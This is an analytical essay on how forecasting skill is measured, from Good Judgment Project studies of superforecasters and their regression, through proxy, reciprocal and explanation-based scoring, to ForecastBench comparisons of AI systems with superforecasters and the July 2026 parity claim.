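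The groups stayed apart for two years, with an average gap of 0.54 standard deviations of the scores on a single question. People's average scores varied less, with a standard deviation of only 0.29 in the same units, because averaging over many questions removes much of the noise. The gap between the groups was therefore almost twice the typical spread between people. The researchers chose the groups using the first 25 questions to close and compared them on the others, so a lucky start alone could not have produced the gap.

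They also estimated the reliability of scores over the full two seasons at 0.88, using a standard statistic called Cronbach's alpha. People had answered 121 questions on average, so the reliability formula implies that the noise in one question was about four times the spread in lasting differences between people. This is close to the ratio implied by Merkle and colleagues' correlation for the project's most active volunteers.

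### Selection, teams and effort

Differences in scores that last from one season to the next don't necessarily reflect differences in ability, because forecasters' circumstances also carried over. People whose group continued into the second season stayed in it, so someone on a team in the first season was usually on a team in the second.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with being on a team and 0.17 with training. If people's conditions and these correlations stayed the same each season, being on a team would produce a correlation of 0.30² = 0.09 between seasons, and training would add 0.17² = 0.03. Together they could account for only about 0.12 of the year-to-year correlation of 0.65, which leaves most of it to differences between the people.

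The elite teams are a bigger problem for inferring talent from the superforecasters' record. In the second season, superforecasters had a title, talented teammates and training in probabilistic reasoning. They also worked much harder than everyone else, answering 95 questions on average, compared with 61 for members of regular teams, and making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6. Mellers told Luckbox that the elite teams were "our best, strongest intervention", which describes a treatment rather than a way of finding talent.

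Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, separated the effect of the elite teams from the quality of the people in them. They used a regression discontinuity design, comparing forecasters who barely made the cutoff for an invitation with those who barely missed it. The two groups were about equally good, so chance largely decided who was invited, and the comparison works much like a randomised experiment. They included people who had answered at least 45 questions in the first season and at least 30 in the second. Some people declined their invitations, and those who accepted may have been more motivated, so the researchers compared people by whether they were invited, not whether they joined.

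An invitation to join an elite team improved second-season accuracy by 0.265, with a standard error of 0.035. That is almost as large as the standard deviation of people's average scores, which was 0.29 on a similar scale.

The benefit of the elite teams could explain why the superforecasters showed no regression to the mean. On a bell curve, the top 2% are on average 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean, which is 0.70 if the standard deviation is 0.29. With a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, we would expect them to keep 65% of this lead, or 0.46, and lose about 0.25. The benefit of the elite teams would then have cancelled the loss almost exactly. The inputs to this calculation come from different analyses, so the close match is partly a coincidence. Still, a good part of the superforecasters' first-season lead could have been luck, even though they showed no regression.

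The regression discontinuity measures the invitation's effect on people near the cutoff, who may have gained more or less from their new teammates than the best forecasters did. It also cannot separate the effects of the title, the training, the shared information and the extra effort, which all came with the invitation. Tetlock and colleagues planned experiments on the title to find out how well ordinary forecasters would do if told they were "late bloomers", and how well superforecasters would have done without the "super" label.

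The most informative experiment would have left a random half of each year's top scorers in their old conditions. The project invited everyone who qualified, so the only top scorers left in their old conditions were those who declined.

Other sceptics accept that the differences last but attribute them to effort. A participant who replied to the forum question *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* writes that many of the poorer performers stopped forecasting and left their forecasts out of date, while the best checked the news often. The best sometimes changed a forecast after the event had already happened, a couple of days before the question closed, which noticeably improved their time-averaged scores. The participant credits the time they invested rather than natural ability.

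Good evidence supports part of this. In the data of Mellers, Stone and colleagues, the number of forecasts a person made per question correlated with accuracy at 0.49, more strongly than any psychological test, training or teamwork did. But last-minute updating cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers scored only people's first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared, as expected, but the other associations with accuracy remained strong. In the table above, the superforecasters' lead over trained regular teams was 0.075 in the first week and 0.045 in the last, so they were furthest ahead when there was the least news to react to.

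The project's researchers concluded in a 2015 paper that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Atanasov and Himmelstein use "talent" to mean consistently demonstrated skill, whether or not it is inborn.

Someone choosing forecasters may not need to know whether a good record comes from ability or hard work, as long as the hard work continues. The difference matters when conditions change, because a superforecaster who revised each forecast eight times with the help of 11 capable teammates may be less accurate when she fills in a survey about AI alone in an afternoon.

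### The Good Judgment Open comparison

Good Judgment Open is a forecasting site that anyone can join. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, collected 441 yes-or-no questions from it that had closed before April 9, 2019. They kept the 2,284 users who had written at least five reasonably long explanations of their forecasts, and ranked them by Brier score after adjusting for question difficulty. The top 500 had better scores than the bottom 500 in every year of the data.

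This is much weaker evidence than the project's similar result, despite the larger group, because Zong and colleagues ranked people on their whole record and then divided the same record by year. Someone who was lucky in 2017 is more likely to be in the top 500 because of it, and will then appear to have been a skilled forecaster that year.

The effect could be large, because most of these people made few forecasts. Excluding the most active users, people in both groups averaged a little over nine. If each person made ten forecasts and luck alone determined the scores, picking the top and bottom 500 of 2,284 would produce a gap of about 0.85 standard deviations between the groups, and the gap would be about the same every year.

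Zong and colleagues also ranked users by the score of their earliest forecast, and 62% of the top 100 finished in the better half of the final ranking, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This may not show that skill persists, because the final ranking includes the earliest forecast. For someone with ten forecasts, it makes up a tenth of the total, and this overlap alone could produce a figure of that size.

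A fair comparison would rank people on one set of questions and score them on another. Mellers, Stone and colleagues did this by ranking people on the first 25 questions to close and following them on the rest. Zong and colleagues mainly studied whether the language of an explanation reveals skill, and their yearly comparison was a check in an appendix. People on Good Judgment Open may well differ in lasting ways, as those in the Good Judgment Project did, but the yearly comparison would look the same if they did not.

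### Transfer between topics

Within the project, people who forecast well on one kind of question tended to forecast well on others. Mellers, Stone and colleagues sorted the 199 questions by region (such as the eurozone, Latin America or China), by how long they stayed open, and by format (such as yes-or-no or multiple choice), then scored each person separately on each kind. All the correlations were positive. They also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying causes behind a set of correlations, and a single factor captured much of the variation for each way of sorting the questions.

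General forecasting ability would produce a single factor, but so would effort. Someone who checks the news every day will do better on questions about both Latin America and China, as would someone with a good team.

People's accuracy also depended partly on knowledge specific to the subject. The volunteers took true-or-false tests of current affairs, with items such as whether Azerbaijan and Armenia had formally settled their border dispute. Their combined scores on these tests correlated with accuracy at 0.22, the same as their combined scores on the intelligence tests. Unlike intelligence, knowledge of border disputes in the Caucasus should not help with questions about AI.

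The questions were political and economic, and technology was at most a minor subject. Forecasters mostly did well by expecting little to change, since the status quo usually held. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues describe an exception, a question about whether a clash in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the base rate for a period of that length, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a Brier score of 0.72 on this question, slightly worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. One bad result is not evidence against the trained teams' methods, but habits that work when change is rare could hurt accuracy in a field where it is common.

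Evidence from outside the project is mixed. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a sceptical review, puts the forecasters' edge over experts at only about 3% in the one study that compared a crowd of each. It also cites CSET Foretell, a technology and security tournament in which one team's relative Brier score was four times better than that of a team of supposedly top forecasters. The better team included one of the review's authors, and a single tournament is a small sample. The review still treats superforecasting as real, based on its authors' own experience. It suggests that expertise may matter more in machine learning than in politics, where Tetlock's earlier work found that experts forecast poorly.

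The project's questions also covered a narrow range of horizons. They stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, so the finding that accuracy carried over from short questions to long ones applies to periods of up to about 14 months. Tetlock's earlier study of experts, which began in the 1980s, asked about events up to five years ahead, and the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. Those experts had no training, teams or leaderboards, so comparing them with the project's forecasters does not isolate the effect of horizon. But the project scored no forecasts five years ahead, let alone any about the middle of the century.

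## Signs of skill that do not wait for questions to resolve

Ranking forecasters by their record is slow. Each season of the Good Judgment Project lasted about nine months and included more than 100 questions, and forecasts about AI in 2040 cannot be scored in time to choose a forecaster today. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of skill that they can measure before the outcomes are known.

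Atanasov and Himmelstein compared many of these signs in one group of 515 Good Judgment Project volunteers who worked alone. They split each person's questions at random into two halves and checked how well a measure taken on one half predicted accuracy on the other. They compared test scores and biographical facts, which don't depend on the questions, directly with accuracy. The table gives the strength of each correlation.

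| Sign of better accuracy | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
| Forecasts close to the crowd's | 0.60 |
| First forecasts close to the crowd's | 0.52 |
| Small updates | 0.45 |
| Frequent updates | 0.32 |
| High scores on reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| First forecasts far from 50% | 0.15 |
| High scores on political knowledge tests | 0.10 |
| An advanced degree | 0.01 |
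| High self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Noise in the accuracy scores limits all these figures, so even a perfect measure of lasting skill would correlate with those scores at only about 0.86, the square root of 0.74.

Credentials and confidence, which people often go by, are the weakest signs of forecasting skill. This may also be true in technical subjects. In two studies of forecasts about biomedical research, the h-index, a measure of how much a scientist publishes and gets cited, correlated with accuracy at 0.00 and 0.15. Physicians who had worked on a clinical trial predicted its result slightly worse than outside observers, though the difference was not statistically significant.

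### Tests of reasoning

People can take a reasoning test before they make any forecasts. Himmelstein and colleagues found that intelligence, measured before a later IARPA tournament began, consistently predicted accuracy. Across the studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed, scores on individual tests of number skills and pattern-finding mostly correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.15 to 0.30.

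In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) found a much stronger relationship. They recruited 170 people on Facebook and gave them a set of tests that produced 20 scores per person. One test measured denominator neglect, the tendency to treat 9 in 100 as more than 1 in 10. The participants also forecast 15 quantities that change over time, giving a middle estimate and a range for each. Their average test scores correlated 0.70 with their forecasting accuracy. In a second study, with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation was 0.67.

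The full set of tests took 103 minutes, so the researchers designed a shorter, adaptive version. Their model estimates how much each test reveals about people at each level of ability. Everyone starts with the test that reveals most about an average person. The procedure then estimates the person's ability and chooses the test that should reveal most about someone at that level, either in total or per minute. When the researchers simulated this procedure with the first study's data, the first test alone had a correlation above 0.5 with forecasting accuracy, and the correlation levelled off after about an hour of testing. Most people would have received the tests in much the same order, so a fixed order would do almost as well. A fixed selection lasting 17 minutes had a correlation of 0.61.

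These correlations are so much higher than the 0.27 in the table partly, I suspect, because of who took the tests.

The project's volunteers nearly all had degrees and had chosen to join a forecasting tournament, so their abilities probably varied less than those of people recruited on Facebook. If the relationship between test scores and forecasting accuracy is the same at every score level, a correlation of 0.70 falls to about 0.31 in a group whose test scores have a third of the standard deviation. The two groups also answered different kinds of questions, and extending a numerical trend is closer to what the tests measure than forecasting a coup is.

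Most of the tests reveal more about people of below-average ability than about the best, which matters when choosing among people who are already good. Scores are also capped at the top score from the first study.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a Forecasting Research Institute team led by Mark Himmelstein, combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions in a one-hour test. Test scores explain 75% of the variation in people's accuracy (a correlation of 0.87). Tasks on using base rates and updating on evidence predicted accuracy even after the team controlled for general intelligence.

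However, only part of this test can be scored without waiting for questions to resolve. In a newsletter post also called *the forecasting proficiency test*, a Good Judgment Project participant describes an earlier version that explained more than 60% of the variation. The reasoning tasks alone explained about 40%, and the forecasting questions took a month or more to resolve.

Two-thirds of the superforecasters who took the test scored above the 75th percentile. The test is a useful but weak filter. If 2% of applicants are as good as superforecasters, keeping only the top quarter of scorers would raise that share to about 5% but exclude a third of the applicants who are that good.

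### How people update

Atanasov and Himmelstein also measured how people update their forecasts while questions are open. Update frequency is the number of different forecasts a person makes per question, and update size is the average distance between one forecast and the next. Someone who moves from 20% to 25% to 30% has an update size of five percentage points. People who updated often and in small steps tended to be more accurate.

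How often people update their forecasts is a very stable habit. Their update frequencies on two halves of their questions have a correlation of 0.98. Update frequency is linked with accuracy partly because time-averaged scores reward people for keeping their forecasts current.

Update size was the better predictor of the two, and far better than a questionnaire on open-mindedness, which had a correlation of only 0.10. Large jumps may mean that someone started with a poorly considered forecast or overreacts to news, but they can also be the right response to big news. In a field where a single product release can settle several questions, people who pay attention could therefore score worse on this measure. Forecasters could also fake it easily if they knew that someone was using it to select them.

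### Scores against the crowd

The best predictor of forecasting skill that is available before questions resolve is how close a person's forecasts are to everyone else's. A proxy score replaces the outcome in the Brier score with the crowd's combined forecast, c, so a forecast of p scores (p − c)².

The method works because a crowd is usually more accurate than most of its members. If the event's true probability is q, and the crowd is off by random errors that average zero and have variance v, the expected proxy score is

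(p − q)² + v.

The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the true probability, so the Brier score and the proxy, which scores forecasts against the crowd's, both reward forecasts close to q. The proxy can be less noisy. For a coin-flip event, q(1 − q) is 0.25, whereas v, the variance of the crowd's error, is only 0.01 if the crowd is typically off by ten points. Under ideal conditions, one unresolved question would therefore separate two forecasters as well as 25 resolved ones.

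Real crowds are less helpful. In an earlier study that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, the forecaster in a pair with the better proxy score on 30 questions was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time. In another, 175 people forecast the same 11 events, and their proxy scores on some of the events had a correlation of 0.44 with their Brier scores on the rest.

Proxy scores still add information when some outcomes are available. Atanasov and Himmelstein fitted a regression that drops any measure that contributes too little. Without any outcomes, the regression gave the most weight to proxy scores, followed by how far people's first forecasts were from 50%. When they added accuracy on half of the questions, proxy scores on the other half had the largest weight of any single measure.

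The formula depends on the crowd's errors averaging zero. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance, one forecaster says 40%, another says 10%, and the event happens.

| Forecast | Proxy score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1225 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.0025 | 0.81 |

The first forecaster has a much better Brier score, but the second has a much better proxy score. One event does not prove that the first is more skilled, so suppose that 40% was the right probability. Over many such questions, her Brier score would average 0.24 and his would average 0.33, so the outcomes would eventually show that she is better. But his proxy score would still be better, however many questions they answered. Anyone who said less than 40%, even 0%, would get a better proxy score than hers.

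If the crowd is off by k, a perfect forecaster gets a proxy score of k². Anyone whose error is in the same direction as the crowd's and less than twice as large gets a better proxy score.

If the crowd's errors go in both directions, they cancel. Suppose the crowd is 35 points too low on half of the questions and 35 points too high on the other half. A perfect forecaster then has an average proxy score of 0.1225, while someone who is always 30 points too low averages 0.2125, so the more accurate forecaster is ahead again. Proxy scores become misleading when the whole crowd errs in the same direction on many questions. This is a serious concern for AI, where forecasters have tended to underestimate progress together, because proxy scores would then penalize the people who anticipated it.

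Choosing a better crowd, such as superforecasters, helps only if they don't share the original crowd's bias. Surrogate scoring estimates the crowd's bias instead of assuming there is none. It did slightly better than proxy scoring at picking out top forecasters, but it depends on a good model of the bias.

Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge that these measures may miss accurate forecasters with unusual views. They still expect such measures to be the most valuable kind in a tournament on existential risk with horizons of up to a century, because accuracy scores would arrive too late. They are right that the alternatives are poor, but crowds also get the least feedback on such long-range questions, so a shared bias could go unnoticed for decades.

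### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring asks forecasters to predict another group's combined forecast and scores them on how close they come. The other group may consist of people with good forecasting records. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why this could produce accurate answers. If each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

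In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method by randomly assigning forecasters to different incentives. Forecasters rewarded by reciprocal scores were as accurate as those rewarded by a proper scoring rule based on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try, but a comparison of group averages doesn't show whether a person's reciprocal score predicts her later accuracy.

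Shared biases are also a worse problem for reciprocal scoring than for proxy scoring. A forecaster who believes 40% but expects the other group to say 5% gets her best reciprocal score by saying 5%, so she is rewarded for withholding her own estimate. Under proxy scoring, she would at least have a reason to doubt the method and might still report 40%. The Bayesian Truth Serum, an older method, avoids this by asking people for both their own answer and their estimate of the crowd's average answer. It favors answers that turn out to be more common than people expected, and it has done well on questions where the obvious answer is wrong.

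In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring as a supplement to accuracy scores for topics that are hard to score objectively, such as long-range scenarios. They argue that even modest gains in information, limited to a horizon of one to five years, would be very valuable. Their case is strongest where the main problem is careless forecasting and weakest where the forecasters share a mistaken view.

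### Written explanations

Forecasters often explain their reasoning, and those explanations contain evidence of skill that doesn't depend on agreeing with anyone. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* analysed 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, gave each explanation 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 60 patterns, such as using base rates or oversimplifying, and a regression combined the points into one score. The analysis cost about $400.

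The score of a single explanation had a correlation of only 0.19 with the forecast's accuracy relative to the crowd. Averaging the scores over a person's explanations raised the correlation to 0.51, compared with 0.39 for older methods of text analysis. Forecasters did better when they considered timing and gave explanations that matched their probabilities, and worse when they oversimplified or ignored past cases. In a comparison across seasons, the correlation with the current season's accuracy was 0.70 for the previous season's accuracy, 0.57 for update size and 0.55 for the explanation score.

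GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcomes of the questions from 2011 to 2015, which could have influenced its ratings. The researchers applied the same scoring, without refitting it, to a new study whose questions resolved in summer 2025, after the training data ended. The correlation was 0.46 across 2,221 people, so exposure to the outcomes probably explains little of the result.

On one sample from the project, human ratings of single explanations had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the model-based score. The raters strongly preferred longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. In the newer study, human ratings were slightly better than the model-based score for single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16) but worse for ranking people (0.33 against 0.46).

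Like the reasoning tests, explanation scores are better at finding weak forecasters than at finding the best. When the researchers sorted people into nine equal groups by score, average accuracy rose by 0.24 standard deviations across the bottom three groups and by 0.08 across the top three. The method also measures what people write, which may differ from how they reached their forecast. Anyone who knew which patterns raise the score could ask a language model to write an explanation that uses them.

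### Logical consistency in language models

A language model can answer thousands of related questions in an afternoon, so researchers can check whether its probabilities are consistent before any of the questions resolve. For example, if it gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning, at least one of those probabilities is wrong.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure the size of such an error by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model. Let a be the model's probability for the event and b its probability for the event not happening. The bettor moves both prices to consistent values, choosing them so that the profit is the same whichever way the event turns out. With the standard type of automated market they assume, that profit is

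−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

The inconsistency score is zero when the two probabilities, a and b, add up to 1. For 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. For 89% and 1%, whose sum also misses 100% by ten points, it is about 0.057, because the same gap counts for more near 0% or 100%.

They applied ten checks of this kind to eight models, with and without written reasoning, on 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 questions that they generated from news articles. They then compared each system's inconsistency with its Brier score. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set but −0.36 on the second, where the more consistent systems tended to be less accurate. A check on conditional probabilities tests whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both. Its correlations were much stronger,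 at 0.92 and 0.71.

A model that always answers 50% passes the negation check perfectly, because 50% and 50% add up to 100%, but it fails the conditional check, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. The conditional check is harder because passing it takes different probabilities that fit together, which is closer to having a coherent picture of the world.

Some of the correlation between consistency and forecasting accuracy arises because more capable models tend to do better at both. Error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two question sets, compared with 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten consistency checks combined. The sample was also small, and all the models date from 2024.

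Making a model's forecasts more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate. One system asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers until they fit together better. The answers became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks. Training models to pass these checks could therefore make the checks less informative about forecasting skill.

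The researchers have also published 3,000 checks based on questions that resolve by 2028, so people can compare models on long-range forecasts now. The main limitation for such forecasts is that the checks test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, not whether they are too high or too low. A model that greatly underestimates the pace of AI progress could pass every check.

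## Ranking language models on unresolved questions: ForecastBench

Consistency checks can't replace scoring forecasts against outcomes, but a language model tested on past events may have already read about them. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem with ForecastBench, which consists entirely of questions whose answers are not yet known.

### How a round works

Every two weeks the Institute releases 500 questions, which Bastani and colleagues describe as 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. Software writes the dataset questions by filling in templates with figures from public sources such as Yahoo! Finance, Wikipedia and ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest. One from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in the 30 days before December 27. The market questions come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND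 Forecasting Initiative. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. ForecastBench treats the crowd's forecast on any of these sites as a market price, even where no money changes hands.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes software that picks questions ten days before forecasts are due. Developers receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline, which leaves too little time to answer them all by hand. Dataset questions come with the latest value of the series, and market questions with the price on the day the software picked them. Dataset questions require forecasts at up to eight horizons, from a week to ten years, while market questions require only one forecast. The software updates the scores every night as questions resolve.

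The Institute keeps two main leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard ranks models working without tools or market prices. The tournament leaderboard ranks systems that can use anything their developers choose, including web search, several models at once and the market price. An entrant's overall score is the average of its scores on the two halves of the question set. The dispute over whether AI has caught up with the best human forecasters concerns the tournament leaderboard.

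### The human baseline

All the human forecasts come from one survey in July 2024. Karger and colleagues drew 200 questions from the models' set and recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters. Each member of the public answered 20 questions in an hour. The superforecasters had nine days and first answered 20 questions each on their own. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and reasoning, discuss them, and answer more questions. Each question received answers from at least three superforecasters, and from about eight on average. The superforecasters' entry on the leaderboard uses the median of their answers to each question.

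In the first results, the superforecaster median had a Brier score of 0.096. The public's median scored 0.121, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. The best model without access to market prices scored 0.136. The superforecasters' lead over both the public and the models was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Many of the market questions were still open, so Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on those against the latest market price, a form of proxy scoring.

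### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The leading systems of 2026 and the superforecasters answered no questions in common, so comparing them depends on the difficulty adjustment, which works differently for the two halves of the benchmark.

For a market question on the tournament leaderboard, difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Subtracting it from the forecaster's Brier score gives the forecaster's edge over the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a detailed forum analysis of the benchmark, reports that superforecasters scored 0.0830 on the 57 of their market questions that had resolved by August 2026, while the market scored 0.1003. Their adjusted score was therefore −0.0173 before the formula added back the average difficulty. Comparing this with an AI system's edge in 2026 assumes that the market was equally hard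 to beat in 2024 and 2026. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because traders now use AI, the comparison understates how well the newer systems forecast.

Dataset questions have no market price, so comparing scores across years depends on older models that forecast in both. Suppose an older model averaged 0.15 on the 2024 questions and the superforecasters averaged 0.10. On the 2025 questions, the older model averaged 0.20 and a newer model averaged 0.14. The older model's scores suggest that the 2025 questions were harder by 0.05, so the newer model's 0.14 corresponds to 0.09 on the 2024 questions, which is better than the superforecasters' 0.10.

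But the older model may have done worse in 2025 partly because its knowledge had gone out of date. If that explains half of the decline, the newer model's adjusted score is 0.115, which puts it behind the superforecasters. To guard against this, the Institute leaves models out of the estimate once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. As a result, a comparison across two years needs a longer chain of models, and each link adds some error.

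The Institute also tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ranking was known. According to Dominus, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for raw Brier scores. This is good evidence that some adjustment is better than none. But a simulation can't show how fast real models' knowledge goes out of date or how accurate real markets are.

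### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the Institute began to report scores on a new scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

Perfect foresight gives an index of 100%, always forecasting 50% gives 50%, and a Brier score of 0.09 gives 70%. A forecaster with an index of 70% did as well as someone who gave a 70% chance to everything that happened and a 30% chance to everything that did not. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right.

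Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index is a strictly proper scoring rule because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader pointed out that this does not follow, and the Forecasting Research Institute agreed. On a single question, the index is 100% minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and says so, she expects an index of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58. If she says 100%, she expects 70. This incentive to exaggerate matters little on a leaderboard, because the index takes the square root of the average Brier score over many questions. Luck changes that average only slightly, so forecasters still need a good expected Brier score to get a good index.

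The choice of scale makes more difference to predictions of when models would catch up with superforecasters. The Institute had been making these predictions by extending a straight line through the best models' scores. On the same data, the line reached the superforecasters' level in March 2027 with Brier scores and in May 2027 with the Brier Index.

### How long to wait before ranking a system

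A new entrant waits 50 days before it joins the tournament leaderboard. The Institute chose this delay after studying how quickly rankings settle as questions resolve. According to Dominus's summary of the analysis, rankings on market questions level off by then at a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9. That is stable enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, though the summary also reports that roughly 30% of the systems in the top quarter drop out of it.

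A preliminary leaderboard ranks systems sooner, using only dataset questions. A system joins it once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, which typically takes about ten days, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Only one-week forecasts can come due by then, so this leaderboard mostly measures how well a system predicts data series a week ahead.

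The Institute says its analysis suggests that these early results are robust. Good Judgment disagrees, citing four Google DeepMind models that ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, only one of them still did. Both claims can be right, since a ranking can be stable overall while several nearly tied systems move above and below the superforecasters' score.

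### The July 2026 parity claim

In October 2025 the best model on the tournament leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, trailed the superforecaster median by 0.020 in adjusted Brier score. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap had narrowed to 0.017 by January 2026. At that time, two systems built by outside teams shared second place. One, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged eight forecasts from a single model with access to web search. The other, from the forecasting company Cassi, generated search queries, collected news and combined forecasts from several models.

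By July the Institute had concluded that AI had likely reached parity with the superforecasters. Systems had matched them on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system had become the first to rank above them on market questions. The Institute's one-sided tests for a difference in accuracy between the leading systems and the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. If the Google DeepMind system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 14% of the time.

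The data cannot distinguish the systems from the superforecasters, but this doesn't show that they are equally accurate. If the Google DeepMind system were worse by exactly the observed gap, a new test with the same amount of data would detect the gap at the 5% level only about 29% of the time, so failing to detect it is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

The results on market questions leave room for a difference between Cassi and the superforecasters. Dominus puts Cassi's edge over the market price at 0.0220 (95% confidence interval 0.0055 to 0.0403). The superforecasters' edge is 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354). If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the interval for the difference runs from Cassi being worse by about 0.020 to Cassi being better by about 0.029. At the low end, Cassi would trail by as much as GPT-4.5 did in October 2025, when nobody claimed parity. To show that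 two forecasters are practically equal, researchers would have to name a gap too small to matter and show that the true gap is almost certainly smaller.

In 2024 the superforecasters led the best model by 0.026, a difference significant at the 0.001 level, but that lead has since disappeared. The most likely explanation is that the best systems are now close to the superforecasters, at least on the kinds of questions that ForecastBench contains. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he thinks they are now close.

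The Institute listed several caveats. It last surveyed superforecasters in 2024, and the statistical link to their scores becomes less reliable over time. The results depend on which questions happen to have resolved. Many of the confidence intervals also overlap substantially, which the Institute considers more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a stronger claim in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), where he cites the July announcement and writes that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance".

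### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts to clients, disputes the parity claim. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that the Institute compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from July 2024. This objection is weaker if human skill is stable, since the superforecasters' 2024 scores would still be a fair guide to how well they forecast now. But superforecasters can now use language models, and a current team might do better than the 2024 median.

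A more serious problem is that the human score depends on few outcomes. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions and 521 of their dataset forecasts had resolved. The market and dataset halves of the score have equal weight, so each resolved market question counts about nine times as much as each resolved dataset forecast. By the sample-size calculation given earlier for AI agents and market prices, 57 questions are enough to reliably detect an edge of 0.05, but not one of 0.02.

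The effective number of questions, meaning the number of independent questions that would be as informative, is well below even 521. The survey contained 200 questions, of which 90 were market questions, so the 521 forecasts cover at most 110 dataset questions at several horizons each. Someone who expects too many protests in a country next month will probably also expect too many over the next three months.

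Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked under poor conditions, largely alone and with little updating. They did have a group stage for the second half of the nine days, but teams in the Good Judgment Project worked together for a whole season, and being invited to an elite team improved accuracy a good deal. AI systems can't update their forecasts after submitting them either. Good Judgment normally assigns 16 or more superforecasters to a question and lets them revise their forecasts for as long as it is open. ForecastBench does not show whether any AI system can match that service.

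A reader of Bastani and colleagues raised the opposite objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that comparing a crowd's median with a single model is unfair to the model because crowds usually beat most of their members. The objection applied to GPT-4.5 in 2025, but less to systems that average many forecasts, such as xAI's and Cassi's. The crowd's advantage also means that a system that equals the median is probably more accurate than a typical superforecaster working alone, so someone choosing between the two should expect more from the system than "parity" suggests.

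The questions limit what the comparison can show. Good Judgment argues that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It adds that developers now know the templates and sources of the dataset questions and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters could not do in 2024.

Cassi's and the superforecasters' forecasts also cover different horizons. Cassi's leading entry dates from May 10, 2026, so when the Institute announced parity in mid-July, only its one-week and one-month forecasts of data series had come due. The superforecasters' resolved forecasts extend to a year or more ahead. The adjustment can correct for distant questions being harder, but it can't show whether a system that does well at one month would still do well at twelve.

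All the questions have yes-or-no answers. The original benchmark also included 500 combination questions, which were harder for models and asked for the probability that two events would both happen or that only one would. Karger and colleagues estimated the superforecasters' answers by multiplying their separate probabilities, as if the events were independent. These estimates scored 0.076, and the best model scored 0.130. Alexander talked to the Institute's researchers and reports that, about a year earlier, they also found models much worse at conditional forecasts (the chance of one event if another happens). They expected models to have improved since then but still to be behind top superforecasters.

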